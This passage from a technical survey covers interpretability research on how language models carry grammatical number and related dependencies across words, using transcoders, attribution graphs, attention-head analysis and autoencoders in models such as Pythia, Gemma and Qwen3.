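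Another experiment supports the indirect route. When the researchers boosted the planning features while the models continued simple children's stories, the planned word often appeared, but seldom with "a" or "an" in front of it. So an active accountant feature doesn't always make an article likely.

Kim and Lee add evidence about how the article is linked to the noun that follows. They trained a linear map from a model's state just before the article to its state one word later, when it predicts the noun. In late layers, the true next word was among the map's top five predictions about 90 percent of the time, far more often than for randomly chosen positions. They then used the map in reverse to change only the "a" or "an" component of the predicted noun. This reversed the model's choice of article in up to 84 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. The models have only 1 to 3 billion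 parameters, but they kept only cases in which the model had already predicted both words correctly. They say their method doesn't identify the exact computation, which a transcoder graph could show.

The same kind of features appear for "an accountant" and "there is 1 dog left". A model could choose "an" without planning if it treated "an accountant" as a single long word, but Hanna and Ameisen argue that this explanation is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left". Still, the models plan only a short way ahead in these tasks. In rhyming couplets, changing the rhyme features in the larger Qwen3 models often changed the final word, but the words before it led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

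### "Is" or "are" before a number

Of the four tasks, the number task is closest to ordinary subject-verb agreement. In "Now there is 1 dog", the verb agrees with a subject that follows it. The graphs often contain a feature for "1" that activates features for saying "is". Features for 2 and 3 are less common, and features for higher numbers are rarer still. The models may represent small numbers differently from larger ones, or the transcoders may have missed the features for larger numbers.

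Zeroing the planning features made "is" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely. Neither change had a comparable effect on "are". No model ever failed on "are", so there were no errors on which to test whether boosting the features would help. A default could explain the difference between "is" and "are", but so could the larger number of planning features in the "is" sentences. Freezing the other features weakened the effects again, though less than in the article task.

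The default may have several causes. The total of 360 sentences is what you would get by combining every pair of different numbers from 1 to 9 with each of ten animals. If the set was built that way, 80 sentences have the answer "1" and 280 need "are". Every sentence also begins with a plural, as in "There were 5 dogs", which may push the model further towards "are". This makes the task a little like one with an attractor. But the singular comes from a subtraction, not from the form of a noun, so the result doesn't show how a model makes a verb agree with "keys" when "cabinet" comes between them.

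### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

Spanish "el" and "la" mark gender, so this is agreement in the strict sense. It was the least successful task. Recall for "el" was high but never perfect, and recall for "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6. Zeroing or boosting the planning features had little effect, mainly because few sentences had any such features.

Where such features existed, they responded to the word in English. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so a feature for "octopus" carries no gender information, and the model would have to combine it with knowledge of Spanish to arrive at "el pulpo". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the Qwen3 models are not good enough at languages other than English and Chinese. The transcoders could also have missed Spanish features that the model does use. The example sentence begins with "El animal", so a model could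 sometimes get the article right by repeating the first one. A model with stronger Spanish would be a fairer test of whether transcoders can trace gender agreement.

Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "four head of cattle". The noun determines which measure word fits. Choosing a measure word is closer to vocabulary choice than to agreement, but the task has the same structure as the others because the model must choose the measure word before writing the noun.

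The researchers used ten sentences with ten different measure words. In each of the 90 possible pairings, they turned down the features for the upcoming noun in one sentence and turned up those from the other, for example putting "bird" features into the sentence about cows. If the features control the measure word, it should change to the one for birds. The success rate generally rose with model size, from 20 percent to 52.2 percent (47 of 90).

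These graphs often lacked an equivalent of the "say a/an" features. They usually had features for measure words in general, and sometimes one for a specific measure word such as "head", but many measure words had none of their own. Yet freezing the other features cut the effect roughly in half, so part of the effect must pass through intermediate steps in later MLPs that the transcoders don't represent separately and that have no labelled nodes in the graph. The remaining direct effect may come from measure words that are close in meaning to the noun, as with "cup" and "cocktail".

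### Are such features shared between languages?

The English octopus feature in a Spanish sentence raises the question of how far models share features across languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, studied this question in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained small models on mixtures with 20 to 90 percent English, and another on a mixture without English. They then trained cross-layer transcoders on these models and on Llama-3.2-1B.

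For each feature they measured how evenly its activity is spread over the five languages. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the feature's active texts in each language, the score is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. A feature split evenly between French and English scores 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The same pattern appeared when the training data contained no English, and in Llama-3.2-1B, but not in models with only four layers. The middle layers therefore have many features that are used for several languages, while the late layers have more features that are used for a single language.

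The late features also affect which language the model writes in. When the researchers zeroed the late features for one language and added those for another, words in the second language moved up in the model's ranking. Getting the right word usually took further changes.

The attribution graphs suggest that features are shared less between languages when the next word is grammatical than when it carries more content. For sentences such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers had groups of features shared between languages. For "It was a piece" and the French "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup"), where the next word is a preposition, the features belonged mostly to one language. The researchers grouped the features by hand, using only a few prompts.

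None of the prompts tested agreement. Harrasse and colleagues also cite earlier work that used other methods and found common feature directions for grammar across languages, so the preposition results don't show whether a plural-subject feature would be shared across languages. One could test this by running sentences such as "The keys on the cabinet" with their French and German translations and checking which features appear in all the graphs.

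### Filler-gap dependencies

Distant words can depend on each other in ways other than agreement. In "Who did she see?", "who" is the object of "see", although it stands at the front of the sentence. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "see" the gap. A model can use the filler to predict that "see" needs no further object. Several recent studies have looked inside language models for the mechanism that links fillers to gaps, but there appears to be no transcoder study of it yet.

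*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) applies distributed alignment search to Pythia models. This method learns one direction in the model's activations that distinguishes sentences with a filler from matching sentences without one. The researchers then replace a sentence's value along this direction with the value from another sentence and check whether the model now predicts a gap. A direction learned on some constructions also worked on others. The seven types of construction included questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked".

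The filler-gap directions had significantly less effect on subject-verb agreement, which served as a control. This suggests that models don't use a single mechanism for every long-distance dependency. But the result is weak evidence about agreement itself, because the directions were trained to detect fillers, not number.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, applied the same method to a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age 12. Their results suggest that even this model may develop a partly shared mechanism, which varies with the words and constructions.

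However, the method can fit its training examples too closely. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that its results fluctuated significantly when the test sentences used new vocabulary. They relied mainly on activation patching, which copies one component's activation from one sentence into another and needs no training. In Pythia 1B, a few attention heads in the middle layers, especially two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, moved information about the filler to the verb in all seven constructions they tested. A transcoder graph could break this information down into features, but it would not explain why the heads attend to the filler.

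## What do the graphs miss by holding attention fixed?

An attribution graph can show that the plural number of "keys" reached "cabinet". Because the graph holds attention fixed, it can't show why the number came from "keys" rather than from "cabinet" itself. Researchers have found a few heads that carry number, and two groups have built methods for explaining where heads attend. There appear to be no published results from either method on an agreement sentence.

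### Two ways to ignore "cabinet"

A noun's contribution through a head is the attention weight times the signal that the head reads at that noun. A model can ignore an attractor by keeping either factor small. Two invented heads show the difference on "The keys on the cabinet", where a positive total favours "are":

| | Attention to "keys" | Number read there | Attention to "cabinet" | Number read there | Total |
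|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Head 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Head 1 reads the number of any noun and gets the right answer because it attends mostly to the subject. Head 2 attends to both nouns equally, but reads number only from a noun that earlier layers have marked as a subject.

A graph with frozen attention explains head 2 fairly well, because the "plural subject" feature at "keys" has an edge and the features at "cabinet" have none. For head 1, the graph shows a strong edge and a weak one, but not why they differ. If head 1 made the model write "are" after "The key to the cabinets", the graph would trace the error to "cabinets" but wouldn't show why the head attended to that word.

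Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, concede that this gap makes the graphs useless for many prompts. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku read a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later broke off after "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. This shows that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't explain why it attended there. Each edge also sums the contributions of all heads, so a reader can't see what each head contributed.

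The graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* have the same gap, but it probably matters less there. The features for "accountant" and for "say an" are both active at the last word of the prompt, so the step between them doesn't depend on choosing the right earlier word.

### A head that English and Spanish share

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, searched for the components that carry grammatical number in Gemma 2B, an 18-layer model older than Gemma-2-2B. Using pairs such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager", they applied activation patching to each attention head's output at the last word and measured how far the model's preference between singular and plural verbs shifted. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect, followed by head 4 in layer 17.

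Along one direction, the outputs of the layer 13 head fall into two separate groups, one for singular and one for plural subjects. A neuron in the same layer's MLP responds to this signal and promotes "are" and "were" when its value is positive, and "is" and "has" when its value is negative.

The same two heads mattered in Spanish sentences such as "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" ("The engineer who helped the singer"). Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the number direction from 50 English examples and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction from plural sentences had the opposite effect. The other words near the top of its predictions hardly changed, so the direction seems to carry number and little else. But the Spanish verb inside the relative clause also agrees with the subject ("ayudó"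 or "ayudaron"), so a head could get the number from that verb instead of from the subject.

The layer 17 head focuses on the subject noun, but surprisingly, the more important layer 13 head attends broadly to the whole context. By the middle layers, information about the subject had also reached "that" and the verb after it. The head that delivers the number may therefore not be the one that selects the subject, because earlier heads may have done so when they copied the number to those words.

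### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues give the most complete account so far of how grammatical number travels through a model. They used ordinary neurons instead of transcoder features, and followed pythia-1b and ten training runs of pythia-410m from early in training to the last step, 143,000. They searched for the circuit on 400 sentence pairs, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", and tested it on 192 others.

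Their basic measure, the agreement gap G, is the average logit difference between the original sentence's verb form and its partner's. For the finished pythia-1b, G is 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on their partners. Two scores show how much a part of the model matters:

necessity = (G − G(averaged)) / G

sufficiency = (G − G(swapped)) / (G − G(partner))

G(averaged) is the gap after replacing the part's activations with their averages, and G(swapped) is the gap after replacing them with their values from the partner sentence. G(partner) is the gap on the partner sentence itself. For the final circuit, averaging left a gap of 0.76, so its necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78 percent. Swapping moved the gap to −2.29, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / 6.96 = 83 percent. Because the rest of the model keeps running in both tests, high sufficiency means the circuit can override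 the other parts, but doesn't show that it could work without them.

The circuit changed a great deal during training, although the behaviour did not. In pythia-1b, accuracy was already 99.0 percent at step 2,000. The table gives the number of top-ranked neurons at the subject that reach 50 percent on both scores. It also lists the most important head and the lower of that head's two scores.

| Training step | Neurons at the subject | Leading head | Score |
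|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15, head 7 | 49% |
| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15, head 7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13, head 7 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13, head 7 | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13, head 7 | 67% |

The leading head also changed in six of the ten pythia-410m runs. By the end, it was in one of several layers in the last third of the network, depending on the run. (The head in pythia-1b has the same layer and index as the one in Gemma 2B only by coincidence.) Researchers therefore have to find the head that carries grammatical number separately in each trained network.

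Yao and colleagues then reduced the final pythia-1b circuit by hand to 18 neurons and the layer 13 head:

- Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, detect plurals. One in layer 9 averages 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on words that aren't nouns.
- The head carries the number to the position of the prediction.
- Eight neurons there, in layers 14 and 15, affect the choice of verb. Three favour the right form, and five work against it. Ablating those five widens the agreement gap by about a quarter.

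The head's output has 256 dimensions, but one direction accounts for nearly all of its effect. Averaging the output along that direction reduced the gap from 3.48 to 1.01, while averaging the other 255 dimensions raised it slightly to 3.64.

The circuit also worked on most sentence types that the researchers hadn't used to find it:

| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
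| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |
| The guard near the doctors often | | 42% |

Sufficiency was also 82 percent with new subject nouns and 85 percent with new verbs. In the last row, the circuit failed even though the model itself still strongly preferred the right verb, so other parts of the model must handle agreement when an adverb comes before the verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the late neurons may work only directly after a noun phrase, which would make this circuit narrower than the grammatical rule.

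### Why the head attends to the subject

These experiments show what information the head moves, but not why it attends where it does. The two sentences in each pair differ in the subject's number but not its position, so swapping activations between them changes the information the head moves but reveals little about what determines where it attends. The attractor is identical in both sentences, so the swap also doesn't measure how much of the attractor's number the head picks up. The method that ranked the neurons freezes attention, as attribution graphs do, so the ranking would miss a neuron that influences the verb only by changing where a head attends.

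One result suggests how the model might avoid the wrong noun. Yao and colleagues swapped what the head reads at one position at a time. At the end of training, sufficiency was 0.38 for the subject's position and 0.18 for the preposition's. The preposition's sufficiency had been 0.04 at step 18,000. The other positions contributed almost nothing.

When the model processes "near" in "The guard near the doctors", the attractor "doctors" hasn't appeared yet, so a head that collects the subject's number at that point has only one noun to choose from. If the model stores the number on the preposition and fetches it from there later, it partly avoids having to choose between two nouns. The result for "that" in Gemma 2B fits this idea, but neither study tested it. Storing the number on the preposition can't be the whole mechanism in pythia-1b, since the subject's own position still matters more.

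### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues explain attention by splitting each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Before the softmax turns scores into weights, a head's score for a pair of positions is

score = q · Wk

Here q is the residual stream at the position that the head attends from (the query), and k is the stream at the position it might attend to (the key). W combines the head's trained query and key matrices. Sparse autoencoders rewrite both q and k as sums of features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

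score = Σ fᵢ gⱼ (vᵢ · Wvⱼ) + terms with a constant or an error

The sum runs over every pair of a query-side feature i and a key-side feature j, with activations fᵢ and gⱼ and decoder directions vᵢ and vⱼ. The bracket contains only trained weights, much like a virtual weight. The terms add up to the exact score. If the model normalises the stream first, the features have to pass through a linear version of that step.

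Suppose a "subject ends here" feature is active at "cabinet" in "The keys on the cabinet". In this invented example, it interacts with three key-side features of the two nouns:

| Key-side feature | Score for "keys" | Score for "cabinet" |
|---|---|---|
| "Noun" | 1 | 1 |
| "Subject noun" | 2 | 0 |
| "Noun after a preposition" | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 0 |

If the other three words also score 0, the softmax gives "keys" a weight of e³ / (e³ + 4) = 0.83 and every other word 0.04. The first row raises both nouns' scores equally, so it can't explain why the head attends more to "keys". Without the other two rows, each noun would get a weight of 0.32. A frozen graph contains only the final weight of 0.83, not the contribution of each row.

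The method also has to find out which heads matter for an edge of the graph. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the share of one head, called its head loading, is

aₛ × aₜ × (vₜ · OVvₛ) × A

The activations are aₛ and aₜ, OV is the head's value-output matrix, and A is its attention weight. This formula works when only one attention layer lies between the features. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of routes between them grows exponentially with that distance. Between layers 3 and 10 of pythia-1b, a route can use one of eight heads or none in each of six layers. That makes 9⁶ − 1 = 531,440 chains of heads, not counting the different words they could pass through.

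Kamath and colleagues avoid this by replacing transcoders with autoencoders trained on the residual stream of every layer. They draw edges only between neighbouring layers. The drawback is considerable, because the edges again pass through MLPs and may hold only for a single prompt, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. They also tried options closer to transcoders, including a transcoder-like replacement for the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

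### What the split scores revealed

In the "Aunt Sally" text, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in their contribution to those heads' attention scores. Removing the features made the model predict generic names for an aunt instead of repeating "Sally". The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many were enough, apparently because other heads otherwise compensate.

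A question about bananas shows a more serious problem with frozen graphs. Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers depended on fairly generic features at "banana", which didn't clearly explain why the answers differed. But one group of attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another group did so when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads was enough to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No".

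Agreement could conceivably work like this too. If a head attended to a noun only when it was plural, even a feature that just meant "noun" would convey number through that head. A graph with frozen attention would then show an edge from a feature that doesn't itself represent number, and a researcher might well discard it.

None of the cases that Kamath and colleagues describe is about agreement, and the method has important gaps for attractors. It explains attention scores, but a word's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other words. The scores for "cabinet" are available, but a researcher has to look through them by hand to find out what limited attention to that word. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which change W according to the positions of the two words. A preference for a nearer or more distant noun can therefore be missing from the list of features.

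Finally, a feature such as "subject noun" would not explain how the model identified "keys" as the subject. Kamath and colleagues had a similar problem with a multiple-choice question. They traced the model's attention to a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid the input from other words that would have explained that feature.

### Smaller units of attention

Another approach is to make attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. The paper combined this model with cross-layer transcoders. In one graph, five heads accounted for 80 percent of the attribution, compared with more than forty in ordinary GPT-2. Over ten graphs, ordinary GPT-2 needed 3.4 times as many heads as the sparse model to reach 90 percent. The tasks didn't include agreement,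 and the graphs describe the retrained model, which may handle attractors differently from the original.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, leave the model alone and train a replacement for each attention layer. They argue that one head often does several unrelated jobs, and that several heads may share one job. Their replacement, called Lorsa, therefore has thousands of small attention units. At position i, a unit computes

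zᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

The sum runs over the current word and all earlier ones. Aᵢⱼ is the unit's attention weight from word i to word j, and xⱼ is the input to the attention layer at word j. The unit reads a single direction, w, and writes a single direction, u, so its output is zᵢu. Only the K units with the largest zᵢ are active at each word, and training minimises the squared distance between their summed output and the real attention layer's output.

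Because zᵢ is a sum over words, one can see how much each word contributed. With the attention weights from the example above, a unit that reads 3 at "keys" and −1 at "cabinet" would get 0.83 × 3 = 2.49 from "keys" and −0.04 from "cabinet". The attention weight and the value read are both available, so one can also distinguish the two ways of ignoring an attractor. A single unit could represent a signal like the one-dimensional number channel in pythia-1b.

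For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues replaced the 12 attention heads in each layer with about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active per word. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used about 32,000 units per layer, with 128 active. Both replacements have eight times as many parameters as the original attention layers. In an automated test on Pythia-160M, the units were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features, scoring higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and about the same in 15. Some units matched known types of head, such as those that continue a repeated phrase. About a quarter of the units corresponded to computation that the original model spreads over several heads.

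### Complete replacement models

He and colleagues belong to OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University. According to the project page of OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, a software package, the team introduced complete replacement models in February 2026. These models combine Lorsa units for attention with transcoders for the MLPs. With the errors of both added back, one layer's update to the residual stream is

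r(i) = r(i−1) + Σ zu + Σ ad + errors

The first sum runs over the active Lorsa units and the second over the active transcoder features, with activations a and decoder vectors d. A transcoder feature at "keys" can now affect a later feature at "cabinet" in two visible steps:

feature to unit: A × a × (w · d)

unit to later feature: z × (u · e)

Here e is the encoder vector of the later feature. Apart from normalisation, both brackets are fixed weights, so the main advantage of transcoders is kept. Each attention layer also has its own nodes, which removes the long chains of heads. The attention weight A is still a constant in these edges, so explaining it takes a separate calculation.

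In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa unit, the site lists the query-side and key-side features that contribute most to its attention, singly and in pairs. The announcement's example is the familiar Dallas prompt. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers sets of about 16,000 units per layer, with 64 active.

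The main risk is that the graph now describes imitations of both attention and the MLPs. Kamath and colleagues split the score of a real head, whereas a Lorsa unit has its own query and key weights, which He and colleagues found don't simply copy the original ones. The unit could attend to "keys" for a different reason than the model's heads do, or carry the same grammatical number from a different word. Replacing attention as well as the MLPs also adds a second source of error, and growing error led Kamath and colleagues to abandon their own replacement for attention.

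### A test with attractors

For the split scores, the first step would be to find the heads with the largest loadings on edges that bring number to "cabinet". Their scores should then contain a pair of features that favours "keys" over "cabinet" because it is the subject, and not because it is plural or stands in a certain place. A researcher could weaken that key-side feature in the attention scores only, leaving what the heads copy unchanged. If the heads choose the subject by attention, their attention should move to the other noun, with a different result in each of four sentences:

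| Sentence | Normal verb | Verb after attention moves |
|---|---|---|
| The keys on the cabinet | are | is |
| The key on the cabinets | is | are |
| The keys on the cabinets | are | are |
| The key on the cabinet | is | is |

The last two rows are controls. If the verb also changed there, the intervention would have damaged more than the choice of noun. If attention moved but the verb stayed the same in all four sentences, the model probably selects the noun elsewhere, for example in what the heads read. The grammatical number might also come from the preposition, so the same analysis would have to cover the heads that move it there.

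A complete replacement model would need a unit whose activation comes mainly from the subject in all these sentences, whatever the number of the second noun. It may need separate units for singular and plural, because the top K excludes strongly negative activations. Alternatively, only the plural might have a unit, with the singular as the default, which would resemble the plural detectors in pythia-1b. The features listed for the unit's attention should again point to the subject. A researcher would then have to change the same features in the original model and check that its real heads respond the same way.

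Pythia-1b would be the natural place to start, because Yao and colleagues have already found its main carrying head and the sentences the model gets wrong. On those sentences, the split scores could show whether the head attended to the attractor or delivered the right number and later layers overrode it. Using the complete replacement model would first require either training Lorsa units and transcoders for pythia-1b or finding the carrying heads in Qwen3-1.7B.

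## Do connections found in one sentence hold in others?

Some connections hold in other sentences, but studying a single sentence can't show which. A virtual weight is the same in every sentence, but it matters only when the features it connects are active. Many pairs of features have large weights between them but are never active on the same text. An autoencoder study of agreement also found features that a model uses in only some types of sentence. No one appears to have made this comparison for transcoder graphs yet.

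### Large weights that never matter

GPT2-small's residual stream can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but two of the model's transcoders, with 24,576 features each, form about 604 million pairs of features. Most of these pairs are unrelated, but their dot products can't all be zero. If the vectors pointed in random directions, the typical overlap would be about 0.04, where 1 means the same direction, and the largest would be about 0.2.

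Ameisen and colleagues call this problem interference. For example, a "plural subject" feature could have a large virtual weight from a feature for chemical formulas. If no word activates both, the weight has no effect on any verb, but it still ranks among the "plural subject" feature's strongest connections.

They found such connections in their 18-layer research model. Many of the largest weights of a "say a game name" feature connected it to features with no clear relation to games. They then took 1,000 features and checked on about 150 million tokens whether both ends of each connection were ever active together. Even among the largest one-millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion of connections never had both ends active. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because the sample may have missed the texts on which these connections matter.

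Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider interference a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to explaining a model in general. They studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid it. A graph of one sentence contains only the features active in that sentence, so most interference drops out, but the graph describes only that sentence.

### Weighting connections by shared activity

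One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the two features are together. For an earlier feature i and a later feature j at the same position, with activations aᵢ and aⱼ and virtual weight Vᵢⱼ, Ameisen and colleagues compute

TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[aⱼ aᵢ] / E[aⱼ]) × Vᵢⱼ

E stands for the average over a large sample of text, and TWERA for "target-weighted expected residual attribution". The fraction is the average activation of i, weighting each word by the activation of j. Words where j is inactive don't count, and words where j is barely active count little, because weak activations often have no clear meaning.

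If "plural subject" is active equally strongly on ten words of a sample, the fraction is the average activation of the earlier feature on those ten words. The table gives invented values for four earlier features.

| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | Average activation on the ten words | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.16 |
| Chemical formula | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noun | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |
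| Noun after a preposition | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The correction moves "plural noun" to the top and removes "chemical formula", as it should. When Ameisen and colleagues applied it to the "say a game name" feature, many more of the top connections made sense. A feature for ultimate frisbee stayed on the list, and many unrelated ones disappeared.

The last two rows show the correction's weaknesses. "Noun" has a tiny weight but gets a considerable score because it is active so often. Ameisen and colleagues also found that many extremely small weights in their model received strong scores. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the correction, besides removing interference, makes the result depend on the dataset used to measure shared activity.

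The case in the last row is a bigger problem for agreement. The "noun after a preposition" feature keeps the "plural subject" feature inactive at words like "cabinets" in "The key on the cabinets". Because the two are never active together, the formula treats their connection like interference. It could therefore remove a connection that stops the model from mistaking an attractor for the subject. The formula also covers only connections at one position, so it leaves out the path from "keys" to "cabinet" through an attention head.

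Ameisen and colleagues also tried limiting the analysis to a narrow task, addition. They took the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems and looked at the uncorrected weights between them. Most of these connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" promoted numbers ending in 5. The agreement benchmark would allow the same approach, since its sentences are also numerous and uniform. With addition, though, one can test every possible input.

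A third option is to test which weights a model needs. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learned a ranking of the virtual weights in the toy model by Olah and colleagues, then set the low-ranked ones to zero. Zeroing the right number of them lowered the toy model's loss, so some interference weights are slightly harmful. This hasn't been shown for agreement, and the toy model has only 128 × 128 virtual weights.

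### Guessing what a feature does from its connections

If virtual weights describe a feature in general, a researcher should be able to work out what the feature responds to without seeing any examples. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this with nine randomly chosen features from the ninth of GPT2-small's 12 layers. They could look at virtual weights and de-embeddings, and at circuits for texts that activated the feature, but not at the words of those texts. In seven of the nine cases they also ignored which first-layer features were active, because these often reveal the words.

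| Guess | What the feature responds to | Their rating |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| The word "All" | The same | Success |
| "Said" or "told" in an interview | The same | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| Mostly unclear, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| Past-tense synonyms of "catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
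| Not offering or providing something, perhaps in legal texts | The same, in any text | Mostly a success |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A broader kind of local context | Failure |
| Biology as a subject of study | Sciences in general, including psychology and economics | Failure |

The semicolon feature's connections led back to features for semicolons, years, opening brackets and surnames. The researchers inferred from these a citation such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", which turned out to be one of the texts that activated the feature most.

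Seven out of nine is a good result, though one success was a correct prediction that a feature would be hard to interpret. It also isn't a test of weights alone, because the researchers used activations from particular texts to decide which connections to follow. The first failure involved many attention heads and many earlier words. The researchers found connections through attention harder to interpret in other cases too, and agreement between distant words depends on these connections.

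Replacing MLPs with transcoders can also weaken a grammatical distinction. In GPT2-small, the "caught" feature had an activation of 19.97 on "He was caught" but only 0.81 on "He caught the ball", so it responds to the participle and hardly at all to the simple past. When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, and much of that distinction was lost. This is one pair of sentences, but an agreement circuit could lose a distinction between two uses of a noun in the same way.

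### One verb pair or one sentence pair

The best evidence on how agreement connections vary between sentences comes from autoencoders. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained them on the attention and MLP outputs of Pythia-70M and on its embedding and unembedding matrices. They used sentences from the benchmark by Marks and colleagues that test agreement across a prepositional phrase, across a relative clause and within a relative clause. They added 200 pairs with longer relative clauses, such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for".

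The researchers first tried simpler methods, several of which misled them. Comparing only "is" with "are" mixed up number with tense, because these verbs also begin phrases like "is walking", just as "has" and "have" begin phrases like "has walked". They therefore averaged over 367 pairs of verbs. Their score gives less weight to verbs that are unlikely in the context, and penalises an intervention that changes which verb comes next or whether a verb comes next.

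A single pair of sentences was misleading for a similar reason. A feature that responds mainly to people and groups of people, such as "women", "farmers" and "companies", seemed to mean "plural" when the pair was "The child" and "The children". A second plural feature responds mainly to objects, such as "lamps" and "boxes". Graphs of "The keys on the cabinet" and "The guards near the door" could therefore begin with different plural features.

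Another feature, 4:attn:429, promotes plural verbs only when other words come between the subject and the verb. It would look important in "The keys on the cabinet" but play no part in "The keys".

A search for features can also make a general connection look specific to certain sentences. One search based on gradients found three plural-noun features in the first MLP for agreement over a distance, but only one of them for agreement within a relative clause. When the researchers changed the other two by a realistic amount, both strongly affected agreement there too.

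Interventions can also mislead. Turning up one late feature at the last word of relative-clause sentences reliably produced plural verbs. Without the intervention, though, the feature's activity depended on the noun inside the clause rather than the subject. The feature can change the verb in "The man that the dogs see", but the model doesn't use it to carry the grammatical number of "man".

### Routes from the subject to the verb

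To measure a connection, Solinsky and Pakhomov swap the earlier feature's value between a singular and a plural sentence and see how far the later feature follows:

strength = (value after the swap − original value) / (partner's value − original value)

A strength of 0 means that nothing changes, and 1 means that the later feature reaches its value in the partner sentence. For example, making the main plural-noun feature singular moved a plural-verb feature 75 percent of the way in relative-clause sentences. The researchers kept connections with a strength above 0.2 and found three routes:

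- With no words in between, as in agreement within a relative clause, the subject is the last word and its number doesn't have to move.
- On the one-step route, attention carries the number from the subject directly to the last word.
- On the two-step route, attention carries it to the word right after the subject, such as "in" or "that", and from there to the last word.

In every sentence type with words between the subject and the verb, the model used both the one-step and the two-step route. Even in the longest sentences, the researchers found no route with more steps or with a stop at any other word. This is consistent with evidence suggesting that pythia-1b stores some of the subject's number on the preposition.

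The two-step route helps in one type of sentence but can cause errors in another. It ends in feature 4:attn:429, which becomes active on every word of a relative clause after a plural subject. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but information that "lawyers" is plural is already present at that word and favours the wrong form. Removing the feature from the last word eliminated much of this effect.

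The researchers couldn't explain why attention follows these routes. For one important head, they removed each of 1,024 autoencoder features from the vector that determines where the head attends. About 11 percent of the removals cut the connection by more than half, but so did about 12 percent of removals along random directions.

### Plural is marked and singular is the default

In the three benchmark types, all the noun features that mattered in Pythia-70M were more active for plurals. Singular-noun features appeared only in the longer relative clauses. The model seems to mark a noun as plural and treat an unmarked noun as singular. At the output, a feature that selects singular verbs is active by default, and a plural subject suppresses it. This suppression mattered more than the features that promote plural verbs.

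Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only in the token embeddings. The table shows the strongest plural feature in each model and how much the verb preference shifted when they removed that feature from a plural subject or added it to a singular one.

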